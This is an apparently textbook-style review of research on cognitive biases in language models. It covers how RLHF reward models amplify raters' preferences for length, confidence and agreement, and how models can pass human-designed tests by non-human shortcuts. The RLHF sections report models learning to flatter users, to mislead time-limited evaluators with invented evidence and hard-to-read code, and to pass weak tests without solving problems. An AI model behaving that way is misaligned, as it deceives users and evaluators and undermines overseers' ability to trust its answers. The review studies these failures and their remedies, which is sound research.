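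### Copied, exaggerated or new

Models' other biases also vary in whether they resemble people's. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave 30 of their decision scenarios, five for each of six biases, to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in something that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number. The score was the change in the model's average answer as a share of the answer scale, and it was positive if people's answers typically change in the same direction.

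Only anchoring, in which an estimate moves towards a number someone has just mentioned, clearly went the human way. With framing, where people's choices depend on whether they hear about a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, the models reliably moved in the opposite direction from people. Three other biases also leaned the opposite way from people, though five scenarios are too few to be sure, and the last bias was absent. Kraishan took the human direction from earlier research and didn't test people on these scenarios, so some of the reversals might come from the scenarios themselves.

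More reasoning didn't reliably make the models less biased, unlike with syllogisms. One likely reason is that a model can check a syllogism step by step but can't check an estimate that way. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, although that could be chance (p = 0.057).

The results also depend on the test. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was one of the three biases that leaned the wrong way in Kraishan's study. But *DERELAB* (2026), which tested how models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it, found confirmation bias in almost every model, though extended reasoning suppressed it in one, Qwen3-32B.

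Models can also exaggerate human biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study, with 490 people, repeated this result. It also found that, unlike people, all the models except GPT-4o had a bias toward answering "no", so their moral advice could depend on how someone phrased the question. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that both biases also appeared in more naturalistic dilemmas.

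Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for the source of this new bias in ten newer models. Someone who answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" should answer "no" to "Do you oppose?" A model that answers "no" to both might favor the word "no", the position of that option, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately in 1.35 million trials and scored each tendency from −1 to 1.

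With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of −0.91, made up of a −0.70 pull towards the word "no" and a −0.21 pull towards the option printed last. It had almost no tendency to reject the proposals themselves. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased in the usual test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model had a pull of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. The usual test can't detect that pull because it doesn't separate the word "yes" from the act of agreeing.

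When the models instead stated their decisions in their own words, another model could classify those decisions reliably, and the classifications mostly agreed with ratings the models had given on a scale. Much of the apparent moral inconsistency therefore came from the answer format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had found a similar problem in earlier comparisons of models with people, where relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers.

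### Simulating people and advising them

Whether a human bias is a fault in a model depends on what the model is for. A psychologist who tests an experiment on simulated participants needs them to make the mistakes people make. If real people are prone to anchoring, where an irrelevant number sways their estimates, and the simulated participants aren't, the simulation has failed. But someone who asks a model to estimate the value of a house wants an estimate that irrelevant numbers don't affect.

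General-purpose language models often simulate people poorly. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, compared three of them with Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. They used three tasks, including one in which players learn by trial and error which decks of cards pay best. They measured scores and also habits, such as how often a player switches decks after losing. On average, Centaur differed from people by 0.44 standard deviations on these measures, compared with 1.07 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

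Those distances are a flaw in the general models only when the models are used to simulate people. The exaggerated omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found is a problem for both simulation and advice, because it would give a psychologist a false picture of how people decide and push someone seeking advice towards doing nothing.

Dentella and colleagues doubt that developers should try to remove every human bias from models that give advice. They point out that a doctor may have good reason to describe a treatment by its survival rate, and that someone has to choose what replaces a bias. If a self-driving car must hit either one person or three, for example, neither staying on course nor turning is neutral. They suggest that developers could keep the biases that work well in practice, but add that people will disagree about what counts as working well.

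This disagreement is more serious for some biases than others. Logic determines whether an argument about whales is valid, and detention is legally supposed to depend on risk, but there is no comparable standard for how much worse it is to cause a death than to allow one. Even so, a model that changes its advice because someone wrote "oppose" instead of "approve" is making a mistake on any moral view.

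Ludwig and Mullainathan's network could be used to predict judges' decisions or to advise judges. A public defender might want its predictions, including the effect of grooming, because her client will face a human judge. But if a court used the same predictions to recommend whom to jail, it would be advising judges to repeat their own mistakes.

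## What happens when models are trained on the judgments of people who use shortcuts?

The judges in North Carolina decided one case at a time, but when people rate answers to train a language model, a shortcut they use can affect millions of later conversations.

The usual method for training models on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good answers produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.

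### From choices to scores

People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to the choices they have. It gives each answer a score. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts scores into the probability of winning a comparison:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer should win half the time. If A is ahead by 1 point, it should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The data record which answer won but not why, so a win for accuracy counts the same as a win for length.

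The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. To stop it from drifting into nonsense that scores well, developers subtract a penalty from the score, λ times a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard formula for the ideal result of this training. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

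Suppose every answer is either long or short, all the answers are equally good, and the original model writes each kind half the time. When raters compare a long answer with a short one, they choose the long one 55% of the time. According to the Bradley–Terry formula, long answers should then score ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, more than short ones. If λ is 1, the trained model writes long answers 55% of the time, just as often as raters chose them. If λ is 0.12, long answers become exp(0.2/0.12), or about 5.3, times as likely as short ones, so they make up 84% of the total. If λ is 0.04, they make up 99%. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used the last two values of λ. Real training moves toward the ideal result but doesn't reach it.

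A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In this example, the highest-scoring of eight answers is long unless all eight are short, so it is long 99.6% of the time. That would be true even if raters had preferred long answers only 51% of the time, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores.

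Raters also prefer accurate answers, but this may not be enough to prevent the problem. Suppose accurate answers beat inaccurate ones of the same length 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4 points. If the reward model has learned to add 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, an inaccurate answer that is 300 words longer gains 0.6 points and outscores the accurate one.

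### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues tested how much of this happens in practice by training 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of comparisons. The choices in WebGPT came from human raters, those in Stack came from votes on a technical question-and-answer site, and those in RLCD were synthetic. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last two columns show how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

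| Data | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after training | Score gain not due to length | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with a reward for length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the trained model's answers more than doubled in length, and almost all of the improvement in score came from the extra length. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned one. The judges in the last two columns were language models used in place of people, and they may have favoured long answers. That can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT the model trained only for length won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight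 answers from the original model gave 141 tokens and won 48%.

The reward model also relied on length more than the raters did. On WebGPT, its scores for answers to the same question correlated with their length at 0.72 on average. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. Length is often easier to detect than correctness, so the reward model may exaggerate a shortcut that people use only slightly.

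These experiments are old, but newer reward models have similar problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, overconfidence and agreement with the user, as well as new ones, such as a bias towards the style of particular language models. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) measures such biases by averaging the difference in score across pairs of answers to the same question that differ mainly in one attribute.

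### Confident answers

A confident tone can affect ratings even when raters are looking for mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Raters who couldn't see those instructions then judged 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality and another marked specific errors. The researchers also checked a subset carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates.

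The raters missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). This correlation alone doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the scores, since better answers might also sound more confident, but that possibility less easily explains the missed errors.

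The study also compared overall scores with the errors that raters marked. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would score a confident false answer above an admission of ignorance. Hosking and colleagues found some preliminary evidence of this effect. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers had the same quality ratings.

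### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. A statistical model used these labels to predict which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

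The team then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and scored different replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up, also preferred the corrections with explanations overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

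Optimising against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Shapira and colleagues offer a reason. They gave public reward models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so the overall effect of training depends partly on which questions developers use.

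In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a days-old update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that training had put too much weight on short-term signs of what people liked. Those signs came from ordinary users, whose reactions may differ from those of paid raters following instructions.

The newest measurements suggest that people prefer agreement less strongly than this history implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly answers agreed with users in three large collections of human choices. In Anthropic's data, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions,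 and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Agreeing was often appropriate because the user was right.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account in which people teach models to flatter them. The results do weaken it, but a small preference can still matter. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections, compared with 55% in the example about length. Whether training turns this preference into a habit depends on how strongly the other differences between the answers count.

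The results also depend on whose choices developers collect. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own questions, because they share the mistake in the question. The difference fits that conjecture, but the two collections differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a test of it.

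Sycophancy has sources besides raters. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

### Answers that persuade without being right

If evaluators can't check an answer, training might teach a model to persuade them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story or ten minutes for a program, and earned more for correct judgments. They approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version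 of the story task, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read.

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute that paper's evidence. They found that the reward model in the story task never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one version of the story task and didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers.

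The story experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. But it suggests what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has enough information to find the right answer, and the judge can reward only what sounds right. The programming results are less affected, although the setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

### What raters choose and what they would stand by

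In each of these cases, the reward model uses the same features as human raters, which is part of the problem. Raters respond to length, confidence and agreement, so a reward model that gives these features the same weight as raters do meets the human-likeness criterion. The language model then learns to produce those features whether or not the answer is good. A reward model that predicted raters' choices more accurately would stop exaggerating their shortcuts, but it would still reproduce them.

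Learning raters' shortcuts seems acceptable under the human-likeness criterion because the criterion doesn't distinguish the features people respond to from those they would endorse on reflection. Suppose a rater has one minute to compare two answers about the dose of a medicine. She chooses the longer and more confident one, then learns that its dose is dangerous. She would presumably take back her choice and say that accuracy should have decided it, but RLHF trains the model on her original choice.

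Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish three kinds of reward: what developers really want, such as correct answers; the ratings of people with limited time; and the reward model's imitation of those ratings. They estimate the first using experts with no time limit, a method too expensive for large-scale training. But more time doesn't always reveal what someone would endorse, because she may also lack information she needs.

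After reflection, people may still prefer a long answer or one that agrees with them. Someone who asks how to repair a bicycle may want a long answer that covers every step, and someone who is right should be told so. Length is a shortcut only when raters score an answer higher for being longer even though the extra length doesn't make it better. People may also disagree after thinking carefully, for example about how gently to correct a grieving relative.

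### Taking length and style out of the score

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the feature. In the example with long and short answers, subtracting 0.2 points from every long answer would make the trained model write the two kinds equally often again. Shapira and colleagues prove that a similar penalty for agreeing with false beliefs is the smallest change to training that stops sycophancy from increasing.

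Developers can also balance the comparisons so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues found that this worked well on Stack, where the resulting model wrote shorter answers that won 57% of comparisons against those of a model trained the standard way. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length.

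Correcting one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. The average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, so the penalty discouraged it while the reward model still scored confident answers higher.

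The usual checks can miss this, because developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers rather than on the answers a language model writes after being trained with it. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere.

A penalty for sycophancy also needs a classifier to detect it, and that classifier may learn a shortcut of its own. If all the sycophantic replies in its training data were written to users who wanted reassurance, it might learn to recognise those users instead of the sycophancy. The penalty would then replace a human shortcut with a machine one. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* trained classifiers on text in which two features always occurred together, then separated the features to see which one each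 classifier had learned. Sycophancy and lying were among the weakest of the 37 features, so classifiers tended to learn the feature paired with them instead.

*tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better* proposes adding pairs of answers that differ only in something irrelevant, such as length, and labelling them as ties. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a tie pushes the two scores together, so answers would stop scoring higher for being longer. But someone has to know that the answers are equally good. One reader asked how the method would separate answers that look good to a fallible judge from answers that are good, since raters can't label a difference they don't notice.

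### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace raters with a check, such as running a program's tests or verifying a proof. This removes the human shortcuts, because a confident tone doesn't help a program pass its tests. But it works only as well as the check. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing just the two simplest tests, because human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

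A model can also learn to pursue whatever the check rewards instead of what its designers wanted, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. A model that learns to pass weak tests without solving the problem has found a machine shortcut. Developers can often fix this by adding tests, but many questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to apologise to a friend, have no test.

### Experts, written principles and help for raters

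Expert raters can avoid shortcuts that come from lack of knowledge. The researchers who checked answers for Hosking and colleagues found factual errors that ordinary raters had missed. But experts in a hurry still use shortcuts. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators were students with Python experience. They misjudged 31.3% of the programs before RLHF and 45.7% after it.

Another approach is to write down what a good answer should do and have a language model judge answers by those principles. The principles can express what people endorse on reflection, such as correcting a user's mistake politely. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model favoured less sycophantic replies when the conversation included a request for truthful answers. Those replies were still far more sycophantic than the ones chosen by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

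Written principles can also introduce the problem they are meant to solve. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a machine judge reward sycophancy. Training a small language model with instructions that emphasised these values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with instructions that played them down. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it, so the result doesn't count against written principles in general.

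Machine judges also have preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) added filler to answers and found that three language models favoured the padded versions, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude slightly favoured the originals, with a score of −0.12. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones. Replacing people with a machine judge may therefore swap one shortcut for another, or keep the human one if the judge learned it from human ratings.

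Developers can instead keep human raters and help them check answers. A language model might point out possible errors, write tests for a program, or argue against another model's answer. Many raters use shortcuts because checking is slow or they lack the information, and such help addresses these problems. It can also give them a new shortcut, trusting the assistant. Showing raters the passage that contradicts an answer, and not only the assistant's verdict, lets them check the answer themselves instead of relying on the assistant.

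## Can a model be competent if it solves a task in a non-human way?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance, as Noam Chomsky did in 1965. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without being competent, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite being competent.

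Critics have used this distinction to dismiss language models, arguing that they capture how people use words but not the knowledge of grammar behind that use. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this dismissal premature because researchers can now control what a model learns from and intervene on its internal workings.

Quite different methods can produce the same test score. Rmus and colleagues gave 30 short psychological tasks to people and to three leading models. On 13 of the tasks, the models' scores did not differ significantly from people's. On those same tasks, a classifier given details of how each task was done, such as the order of clicks, still distinguished people from models with an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 when given only the scores. Three of the four researchers work at Proof of Human, a company with an interest in telling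 people and models apart. The result leaves open whether the models' methods are worse than people's or just different.

### Three rules about overlapping words

Sometimes the non-human method is clearly worse. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that natural language inference models, which judge whether a premise implies a hypothesis, were getting good scores by following three simple rules.

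| Rule | A premise implies… | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

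The rules usually work. In MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs supported the overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. A model that followed the rule would be right on 89% of the pairs where it applies.

McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote a test, HANS, in which the rules give the wrong answer half the time. They tested four models trained on MNLI. The best, BERT, scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, it scored at least 95% when the rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, it scored 16% on lexical overlap, 4% on subsequences and 16% on constituents, where guessing would give 50%. The other three models scored between 1% and 11%.

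BERT misclassified every example in which the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object of the premise. Other research had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably encoded the relevant information but had not learned from MNLI to use it on these examples.

People found HANS fairly hard too. The 95 online workers who passed simple control questions averaged 76%; another 105 failed them and were excluded. Three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so they were unlikely to be using the three rules.

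When the researchers added 30,000 examples similar to those in HANS to the training data, BERT got nearly everything on the test right. They then repeated this while withholding certain types of sentence. BERT handled some of the withheld types well, but it scored 0% on passive sentences that implied the hypothesis. The added examples still included passive sentences that didn't imply it, and BERT had apparently learned another shortcut from them, that passive sentences never imply the hypothesis.

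Models have since become much better at judging what follows from what, and the best recent ones make almost no mistakes on syllogisms.

### Puzzles that fit more than one rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure a human-like form of general intelligence, so he based the puzzles on ideas that people seem to have from very early in life, such as objects, number and simple geometry.

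OpenAI's o3 passed the average human score on ARC in late 2024. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* whether such models were using the ideas Chollet had in mind. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 test grids of ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". The models received each grid as a table of digits representing colours, and had to state their rule as well as produce the new grid. With access to programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, while people, who saw pictures, got 73%.

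In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude produced that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. It fit every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini, and 19% of Claude's, came with a rule that was either unintended, like Gemini's, or wrong. The figure for people was about 7%, or 9% excluding the many human rules that the team couldn't classify. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw colours and so couldn't be misled by digits. The models may also have used different rules from the ones they stated, although the stated rules matched their grids in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

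The percentages that Beger and colleagues publish also let us calculate how well the unintended rules performed. For o3 with tools, about 275 stated rules were intended, and 137 were unintended but fit all the examples. o3 got the test grid right for 96% of the intended rules but only 55% of the unintended ones. Some of the difference may be because o3 fell back on odd rules when a puzzle was hard. Still, knowing only that a rule was unintended would have been a good reason to doubt it.

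When the puzzles were shown as pictures rather than digits, accuracy instead understated how often o3 found the intended rule. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often understood the puzzle but failed to produce the correct grid.

In another experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". The average score of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, fell from 79% to 65% on the original ARC and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the digits and might be exploiting numerical patterns. But the symbols may also be harder for it to process. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help distinguish between these explanations, because it changes the numerical patterns while keeping the familiar characters.

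Scores are now far higher. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. These scores don't show which rules the model used, but a model that is right 95.8% of the time can't often be relying on rules that fail almost half the time.

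A score also may not show how consistently a model applies a rule. ConceptARC has three test grids per puzzle. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. With one grid per puzzle, a model would therefore often get credit for a rule it can't apply consistently.

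Some of those failures may be slips, since one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, which are weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, and didn't test people. But their experiment with a small network trained from scratch suggests that having too few examples contributes to the failures. The network fully solved 2% of the puzzles when it had three examples of each and 58.3% when it had 24, which is more than any of the much larger models solved with three.

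### Potemkin understanding

Many of the tests developers give language models, such as school and medical exams, were designed for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that passing such a test may mean less for a model than for a person.

An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. This is enough to test people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one good question will expose the mistake.

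Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must understand the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, the set of human interpretations. It could then agree with the correct interpretation, f*, on every question in S and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

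They conclude that a human exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways that people do. They don't need a condition this strong, because an exam could also catch misunderstandings that no person would have. The exam fails only if a model could misunderstand the concept and still answer every question correctly. That is a real danger, though, because people write exams to catch human mistakes.

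To measure the problem, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote a verse that didn't rhyme. The "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong. Where guessing would be right half the time, the share is doubled, so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. The average rate was 0.55 for recognising examples, which means about 27% of the answers were wrong, and 0.40 for both writing and editing them.

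The potemkin study has no human baseline. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection, though it also guesses that people would do better than the models. People can define things they fail to apply. Mathematicians know what "if" means, for example, but they often fail the abstract version of the Wason selection task. People also don't always agree with official answers. When Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgment, the participants' answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. Some of the potemkin tasks also call for judgment, such as spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts.

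Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes shown in their paper, but they support this claim with examples instead of measurements.

Another objection is that a definition is a poor keystone even for people, since a student can memorise one. The team responded by also requiring several correct classifications before a model passed. This helped only modestly. But they then counted a model as understanding a concept only if it got ten more questions right. This is a strict test, because someone who gets each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others, has only a 60% chance of getting ten in a row.

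The team also checked whether models would accept their own examples. On a scale where 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it agreed no more often than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, o3-mini 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. This inconsistency varies widely between models, and the two that scored near 0 were both trained to reason before answering.

### Does a different method mean less competence?

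Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are often too quick to deny that models are competent. They call one form of this mistake "mechanistic chauvinism", which is assuming that a model's solution can't be general because it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people or better.

Their example is addition. Suppose a model has memorised every sum of two numbers below 1,000. It would need a table with a million entries and would fail on 1,000 + 1. It performs well on small numbers but isn't competent at addition. Suppose another model adds from left to right and goes back to correct a digit whenever it has to carry. Most people learn to add from right to left, but if the model's method works for new numbers of any length, it would be odd to say it can't add. On this view, competence depends on how general and flexible the procedure is.

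Whether a sum is right depends only on arithmetic, but in an ARC puzzle several rules fit the examples. The puzzle is about top and bottom objects only because its designer intended it to be, so a model has to share some human expectations to pick the designer's rule. As with film reviews, those expectations determine which answers are right, but they don't determine how a model must reach them.

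### Equal practice for people and models

Researchers can mistake a shortcut for competence, but they can also wrongly assume that a model lacks a competence because it fails a test. Millière and Rathkopf call this second mistake auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks other factors that may have caused the failure.

One example is a dispute about how well language models handle nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are old." The verb "are" has to agree with "keys", although other nouns come in between. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given no explanation of the task. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples to make up for the training that people had received.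 The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

The examples might have taught the models the skill instead of revealing it, and the training might have done the same for people. Either way, comparing trained people with unprepared models can't show which has the better grasp of grammar.

How competent a model appears can also depend on how researchers test it. A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better, or she can check which one the model considers more probable. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank, who found that the second method often gave better results. The direct question requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill from following it.

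It is sometimes hard to tell whether two skills are separate. Language models did well on puzzles that ask how a string of letters should continue a pattern, but they did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without the help of a program. People also have to count, but they can look back at the new alphabet.

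A model may even contain a good method that something else prevents it from using. Researchers trained small networks to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and found that a network could develop a general method while its memorised answers still interfered. Its test scores stayed low until training had removed the memorised answers.

### A defect or a warning?

The two sides agree more than their terminology suggests. Millière and Rathkopf accept that models can be right for the wrong reasons. Beger and colleagues accept that non-human reasoning can be an advantage, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences. The potemkin argument implies only that a test may not measure the same thing in a model that doesn't think as people do, not that a model must think that way.

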